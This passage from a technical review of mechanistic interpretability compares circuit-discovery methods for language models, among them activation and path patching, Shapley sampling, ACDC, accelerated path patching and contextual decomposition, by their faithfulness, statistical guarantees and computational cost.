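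Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether one circuit can contain several mechanisms in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Llama, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object a box holds. The circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from an equal mixture of prompts from the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. High faithfulness therefore does not show that the model uses one mechanism for all the prompts.

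Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task with different wording, difficulty or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

| Task | Pairs where both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
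| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other, or the 5% limit may have left out edges that the harder variant needs.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group prompts with similar edge scores before searching for circuits. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the two variants fell mostly into different groups. The resulting circuits divided clearly by variant in four of those seven pairs, while random groups showed a division in two pairs. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than chance.

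Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits that do the same job, while Rai and colleagues found prompts for one task that seem to need different circuits. These results are compatible because the teams varied different things. Using rarer words does not change the steps needed to copy a sequence, but asking about the eighth object instead of the first might change how the model finds it. Both teams studied tasks that involve continuing a repeated sequence, and on these, all nine pairs that Rai and colleagues tested transferred in both directions.

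Two findings about whether circuits are specific to a task also appear to conflict. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that ablating another task's circuit harms a task about as much as ablating its own, whereas Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for one task could not perform another. Both can be true if two tasks rely on the same MLP layers but each also needs connections that the other does not. Ablating either circuit would then damage the shared layers, while running one circuit alone would leave out connections that the other task needs.

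Three studies suggest that overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits use the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found low overlap between circuits that worked equally well. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports an overlap of 0.23 between circuits that two scoring methods found for the same task, and 0.56 between circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks.

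### Bounding the sampling error

Some doubts come only from testing too few prompts, and statistics can deal with those. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats each claim as an average over a stated population of prompts and interventions. For activation patching, the quantity is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is a logit difference. Recovery above 1 counts as 1, and recovery below 0 counts as 0. Because the score has a fixed range, the average of n independent tests is within

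√[ln(2/δ) / 2n]

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.05, this requires 738 tests.

The formula assumes that the researcher chose n in advance. Someone who keeps checking and stops when the result looks good tends to overstate it. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks. A simple version divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points, which widens the margin at 2,000 tests from about 0.03 to 0.07.

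A second version of the 95% interval is much narrower when results vary little. For each possible value of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value as the results come in. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The interval contains the values for which the gambler has not reached $20.

Asiaee tested IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small, restoring them from the clean run into the corrupted run. Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972. The betting method needed 102 tests to establish that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 0.90, and 357 to establish at least 0.95. The simple method needed 1,875 for 0.90 and could not establish 0.95 within 2,000.

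The framework also lets researchers concentrate on likely failures, as long as they reweight the results to match the original population. If they test many circuits and report the best, they need a stricter error limit for each one.

A circuit can be incomplete even when the interval for its recovery is narrow. Three name movers alone recovered 0.964, and 110 tests established a recovery of at least 0.90. But the name movers' clean outputs already contain the information that earlier heads supplied, so the test cannot show that the earlier heads are unnecessary. Capping recovery at 1 also hides cases where a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

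The result also depends on the chosen interventions. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee swapped internal values between images to test whether a pruned version behaved like the original. The best pruned version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Statistical methods can bound the error of either figure, but cannot determine which test is right.

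Asiaee distinguishes estimating a quantity from identifying a mechanism, and the method covers only estimation. A Shapley value is also an average (of a component's contributions over random orders), so similar bounds apply if those contributions have a known range. Even an exact estimate would give A the same score for the AND gate and the OR gate above. Likewise, more prompts would only increase confidence that each of the ten three-voter sets is sufficient.

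## What each method costs to compute

Computation can be measured in runs, where a run is one forward pass over a batch of prompts with some chosen components ablated or patched. Ablating GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads one at a time takes 145 runs, including one of the intact model. Computing exact Shapley values for the heads would take 2¹⁴⁴ runs (about 2.2 × 10⁴³), one for each coalition.

### Sampling orders

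Researchers therefore estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. Restoring the heads one by one takes about 144 runs per order and gives one marginal contribution for every head. With m orders, the standard error of a head's estimated value is the standard deviation of its contributions divided by √m, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

Heads that make large contributions in only a few orders, as backup heads often do, take the most runs to measure. In the three-head example, P contributes 4 in one of the six orders and nothing in the others, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 1.49. A head with the same pattern in GPT-2 small would need about 222 orders, or 32,000 runs, to reach a standard error of 0.1.

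*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) recommends storing the value of every coalition, because the same coalition often recurs across random orders. This works well with few players. With 144 heads, repeats are common only among coalitions with a single head intact or a single head ablated, so storage would save about 57 of the 14,300 runs in 100 orders.

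The other refinement, antithetic sampling, usually pairs each random order with its reverse. In the three-head example, this halves the variance of F's estimate compared with two independent orders, but lowers the variance of P's by only a fifth. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) compared ordinary and antithetic sampling on problems small enough for exact calculation. With 32 to 1,024 sampled orders, both were much faster than the exact method, and their rankings approached the exact ones as the sample grew.

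### Truncation and bandit sampling

Inception-v3, the image classifier in the Neuron Shapley study, has 17,216 filters, so even one complete order takes more than 17,000 runs. Ghorbani and Zou reduced the cost with an algorithm that works as follows:

1. Draw a random order of the filters and measure the accuracy of the intact network.
2. Ablate the filters one by one in that order. Each drop in accuracy is one sample of a filter's contribution. Ablating gives the same averages as restoring, because every order is as likely as its reverse.
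3. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, stop and record a contribution of zero for every remaining filter. This is early truncation.
4. Update each sampled filter's average contribution and confidence interval.
5. Find the 100th-largest average. In later orders, sample only the filters whose intervals still contain this cutoff, allowing a small tolerance. Finish when there are none left.

The last step comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best slot machines without wasting plays on bad ones. A filter that is clearly inside or outside the top 100 needs no further sampling, even if its exact value is still uncertain.

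Ghorbani and Zou tested the bandit step on SqueezeNet, the smaller face-classification network. Ordinary sampling needed about 100,000 samples per filter. The bandit version needed 8.7% as many on average and fewer than 10,000 for most filters, though filters close to the cutoff still needed many. The values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988.

The saving in runs may be smaller than the saving in samples. When every filter is sampled, the run after one ablation also serves as the run before the next, but a filter sampled without its neighbours needs two runs of its own.

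The figure of 100,000 also reflects a cautious confidence interval. After t samples, its margin of error is

√[2 ln(2/δ) × variance / t] + 7 ln(2/δ) / [3(t − 1)],

where δ is the permitted chance of error, 0.05 in this test. The second term does not depend on the variance. Reaching the tolerance of 0.0001 therefore takes about 86,000 samples even for a filter that never changes the accuracy. Showing that such a filter lies 0.001 below the cutoff takes only about 8,000. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that the intervals are pessimistic, since the bandit version's values were so close to those from the longer run. Ordinary sampling might also have produced a good ranking with far fewer samples, but they did not report a test of this.

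Truncation sped up the algorithm by roughly another factor of ten on Inception-v3, where ablating a random 10% of the filters broke the network. SqueezeNet broke after about 20%, which implies a speedup of about a factor of five. Truncation would help less on a more redundant network. When Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, it could lose almost half its filters without breaking, at least when they removed the lowest-scoring ones first.

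Even with both shortcuts, scoring the filters of Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Neuron conductance, the gradient method used for comparison, took 19 hours. The algorithm went through 3,000 orders and usually stopped before ablating 1,500 filters, which implies at most about 4.5 million runs on batches of 128 images. The paper reports 45 million, ten times that number.

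### When truncation is unsafe

Truncation assumes that the components not yet ablated when the network fails contribute little. If ablating a component never improves the result, the skipped contributions in an order cannot add up to more than the performance left at the stopping point, which limits the error. Ghorbani and Zou report a threshold of 20% accuracy for Inception-v3 in one appendix and 10% in another. At 20%, up to 20 of the network's 74 percentage points could go unassigned, and the scores would then violate the efficiency axiom.

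The limit does not hold if some components are harmful. In the measurements by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the heads outside the IOI circuit contribute 1.44 with the circuit intact and −1.08 with it ablated, which gives a Shapley value of 0.18. A sampler that stopped as soon as the circuit was ablated would replace the −1.08 with zero and give 0.72, four times the correct value.

The logit difference also has no level where it naturally settles. An image classifier that has lost its information falls to chance accuracy and usually stays there, but a logit difference can pass through zero and keep falling, or recover. Before using truncation on a language model, a researcher could run a few orders to the end and check that the logit difference stays flat after the proposed stopping point.

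### Counting routes

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and in each one a route can pass through one of 12 attention heads or skip them all. This gives 13¹² routes, about 2.3 × 10¹³. If we also distinguish whether a route enters each head through its query, key or value, there are 37¹², about 6.6 × 10¹⁸. Including MLP layers and token positions increases the number further.

Path patching tests individual connections, so it doesn't have to list these routes. GPT-2 small has only 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of heads, whereas the number of routes grows exponentially with depth. All the tests share one clean run and one corrupted run. Each test then takes two more runs, or one if the receiver is the final residual stream.

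Searching backwards from the output reduces the number of tests, because only heads that have already proved important become receivers. Treating several receivers as one group reduces it again. For the IOI circuit, the search could consist of four sweeps:

| Receivers | Possible senders | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | 144 | 144 |
| Name movers' queries | 120 | 240 |
| S-inhibition heads' values | 96 | 192 |
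| Induction heads' keys | 72 | 144 |

With the two shared runs, the total is 722 runs, compared with about 19,000 for testing every pair. But a backward search can miss parts of a circuit. If a head's effect is too small for it to become a receiver, the search never tests the heads that feed into it. The search can also miss a head whose opposite effects on two receivers in the same group cancel. Finding backup heads takes another sweep after ablating the primary heads.

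The more general form of path patching tests a hypothesis about a set of routes at once. Copies of a component that receive identical inputs have identical outputs, so computing one of them is enough. A simple hypothesis may need only a few distinct copies of each component, however many routes it covers.

### ACDC

The first widely used program to automate the search was Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced in 2023. ACDC starts with the complete computation graph and works from the output towards the input. At each component, it corrupts one incoming edge at a time and measures how much this increases the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the corrupted model's. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC leaves the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise it restores the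 edge.

ACDC needs one run per edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges when the graph separates queries, keys and values. Counted the same way, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 1.6 million edges. One search for the IOI circuit took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU, using 50 prompts and a simpler graph that treated each head as a unit. Searches that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. *SafeSeek* (2026), a study of the circuits behind safety behaviour, notes that the linear growth in the number of runs often restricts ACDC to smaller models.

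ACDC recovered known structure. On Greater-Than, it selected 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, covering all five types of component in the known circuit. On IOI, the 8-minute search selected nine heads, all from the known circuit, but no negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, ACDC selected those too, along with many heads that the original IOI study had not identified.

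The results also depended heavily on the measure of performance. ACDC distinguished IOI circuit edges from other edges with an AUC of 0.869 when it used KL divergence, but only 0.589 when it used the logit difference. A researcher who does not know the circuit in advance may therefore have to repeat the search with several thresholds and measures, which multiplies the computation required.

Attribution patching needs three passes, however many edges there are. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, its estimates account for only about 27% of the variance in measured effects on a Python documentation completion task, yet it recovers circuits better than ACDC. They explain that selecting edges depends more on ranking them correctly than on estimating the size of their effects accurately. Gradient estimates have therefore largely removed speed as a reason to use ACDC, although researchers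 can still check the highest-ranked edges by patching them individually.

### Accelerated Path Patching

Another way to save runs is to discard unpromising heads before the search begins. Accelerated Path Patching (APP; Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) does this with two pruning scores that take little compute. The first combines the size of a head's weights with the strength of its activations. The second replaces the activations with their difference between the clean and corrupted prompts, so heads that respond to the relevant information score higher. A previous-token head behaves much the same on both prompts, so its second score can be low even when the task depends on it. APP therefore keeps the heads selected by either score and runs an automated backward search on them.

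The pruning removed an average of 56% of the heads. If 44% remain, the number of pairs falls to about 19% of the original, so the typical saving would be about fivefold. The measured savings ranged from 2.45-fold to 14.87-fold across five tasks and four models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5-7B.

Andersen and colleagues report that the circuits were somewhat worse, restoring 70.42% of the original logit difference on average, compared with 76.00% for ordinary path patching. However, the individual results for ordinary path patching in the same table average 74.6%, so the loss may be closer to 4 points than 6.

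The average hides large differences between models, as the results for IOI show.

| Model | Method | Heads in circuit | Logit difference restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Path patching | 21 | 96.95% |
| GPT-2 small | APP | 19 | 82.47% |
| GPT-2 large | Path patching | 193 | 92.60% |
| GPT-2 large | APP | 92 | 68.33% |

In GPT-2 small, APP found 18 of the 21 heads in the ordinary circuit and one head outside it. In GPT-2 large, it found fewer than half of the circuit's 193 heads. APP cannot find any circuit head that its pruning step has discarded.

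Tuning adds to the computation both methods need. The automated search includes a head if its effect is far enough above the average and at least one effect in the sweep exceeds a minimum. Andersen and colleagues tried 16 combinations of these two thresholds. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the ordinary search's results ranged from 13 heads that restored 27% of the logit difference to 115 heads that restored 114%. A faster search is useful partly because it lets a researcher try more settings.

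### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) traces a head's influence through the network without a separate patched run for each effect. It splits the head's output into an irrelevant part, which is the head's average output, and a relevant part, which is the difference from that average. It then uses rules for each type of layer to split every later activation into the part that comes from the relevant signal and the part that doesn't.

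Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, report that contextual decomposition (CD-T) was twice as fast as path patching on a BERT model that classified pathology reports. CD-T is faster because it measures a sender's effect on a set of internal receivers in one run, while path patching needs two.

The rules must also decide how to assign credit for interactions. In the two-layer network from the discussion of path patching, the output of f1 consists of 4 from f0, 1 from the skip connection and a cross term of 4. The general rule in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) counts a term as relevant to a component only if the term depends on nothing else. Under this rule, f0 would get 4 through f1 and 2 directly, for a total of 6,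 the same as its denoising score.

For ReLU activations, the earlier paper instead averaged the relevant part's contribution with and without the irrelevant part, which is the Shapley value for two players. Applying that rule to the square would raise f0's total to 8. A faster calculation therefore still involves a disputed choice about how to assign interactions, because that choice is built into each rule.

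The later version can miss a common kind of interaction in attention. The score between two positions is the product of a query and a key. If a head changes the query but not the key, the product depends on both relevant and irrelevant parts, and the method counts it as irrelevant. The S-inhibition heads affect the name movers mainly by changing their queries, yet CD-T still ranked three of the four among the heads most relevant to them, along with some other candidates.

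Hsu and colleagues compared the later version with ACDC and attribution patching on IOI, Greater-Than and Python documentation. CD-T took seconds, while ACDC often took hours. CD-T distinguished the heads in the hand-made circuits from other heads with an average AUC of 0.97. Attribution patching was about as fast as CD-T and only slightly less accurate on two of the three tasks.

CD-T's circuits matched the full model's performance with fewer heads than attribution patching's circuits needed, but hand-made circuits outperformed both at the same size. On Greater-Than, a CD-T circuit scored 0.761, close to the hand-made circuit's 0.768 and the full model's 0.817. CD-T can treat the same head at different token positions as separate components, and the computation required grows in proportion to the number of components.

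CD-T is fast but loses detail. It combines a head's direct and indirect effects on a later head, so it does not isolate a route as path patching does. Its score between internal heads also ignores sign. This helps it find negative name movers, which ACDC tends to miss, but a researcher needs another test to learn whether a head helps or harms performance.

### Costs for 144 and 1,024 heads

The table compares GPT-2 small with a model that has 32 layers of 32 heads, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Every run uses the same batch of prompts, and a backward pass counts as two runs, a common rule of thumb. The figures exclude tuning and repeated tests. For sparse regression, the figure for 1,024 heads is the range Bair and colleagues used to select five heads, and the figure for 144 heads scales that range by their k log(N/k) guideline.

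Each run also takes more computation in a larger model. Llama-3.1-8B has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Sampling 100 orders in Llama takes about 7 times as many runs, so it takes roughly 460 times as much computation for prompts of the same length.

| Method | Runs, 144 heads | Runs, 1,024 heads | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 145 | 1,025 | One intact run, then one per head |
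| All pairs | 10,441 | 524,801 | Every single and joint ablation of two heads |
| Sampled Shapley values | 14,302 | 102,302 | 100 complete orders, no truncation |
| Path patching, every pair | 19,154 | 1,016,834 | Heads in different layers, plus direct connections to the output |
| Path patching, backward search | up to 938 | up to 6,978 | The output, then three groups of receivers |
| Gradient estimate | about 4 | about 4 | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
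| Sparse regression | about 60–130 | 100–200 | Five important heads and mostly additive effects |
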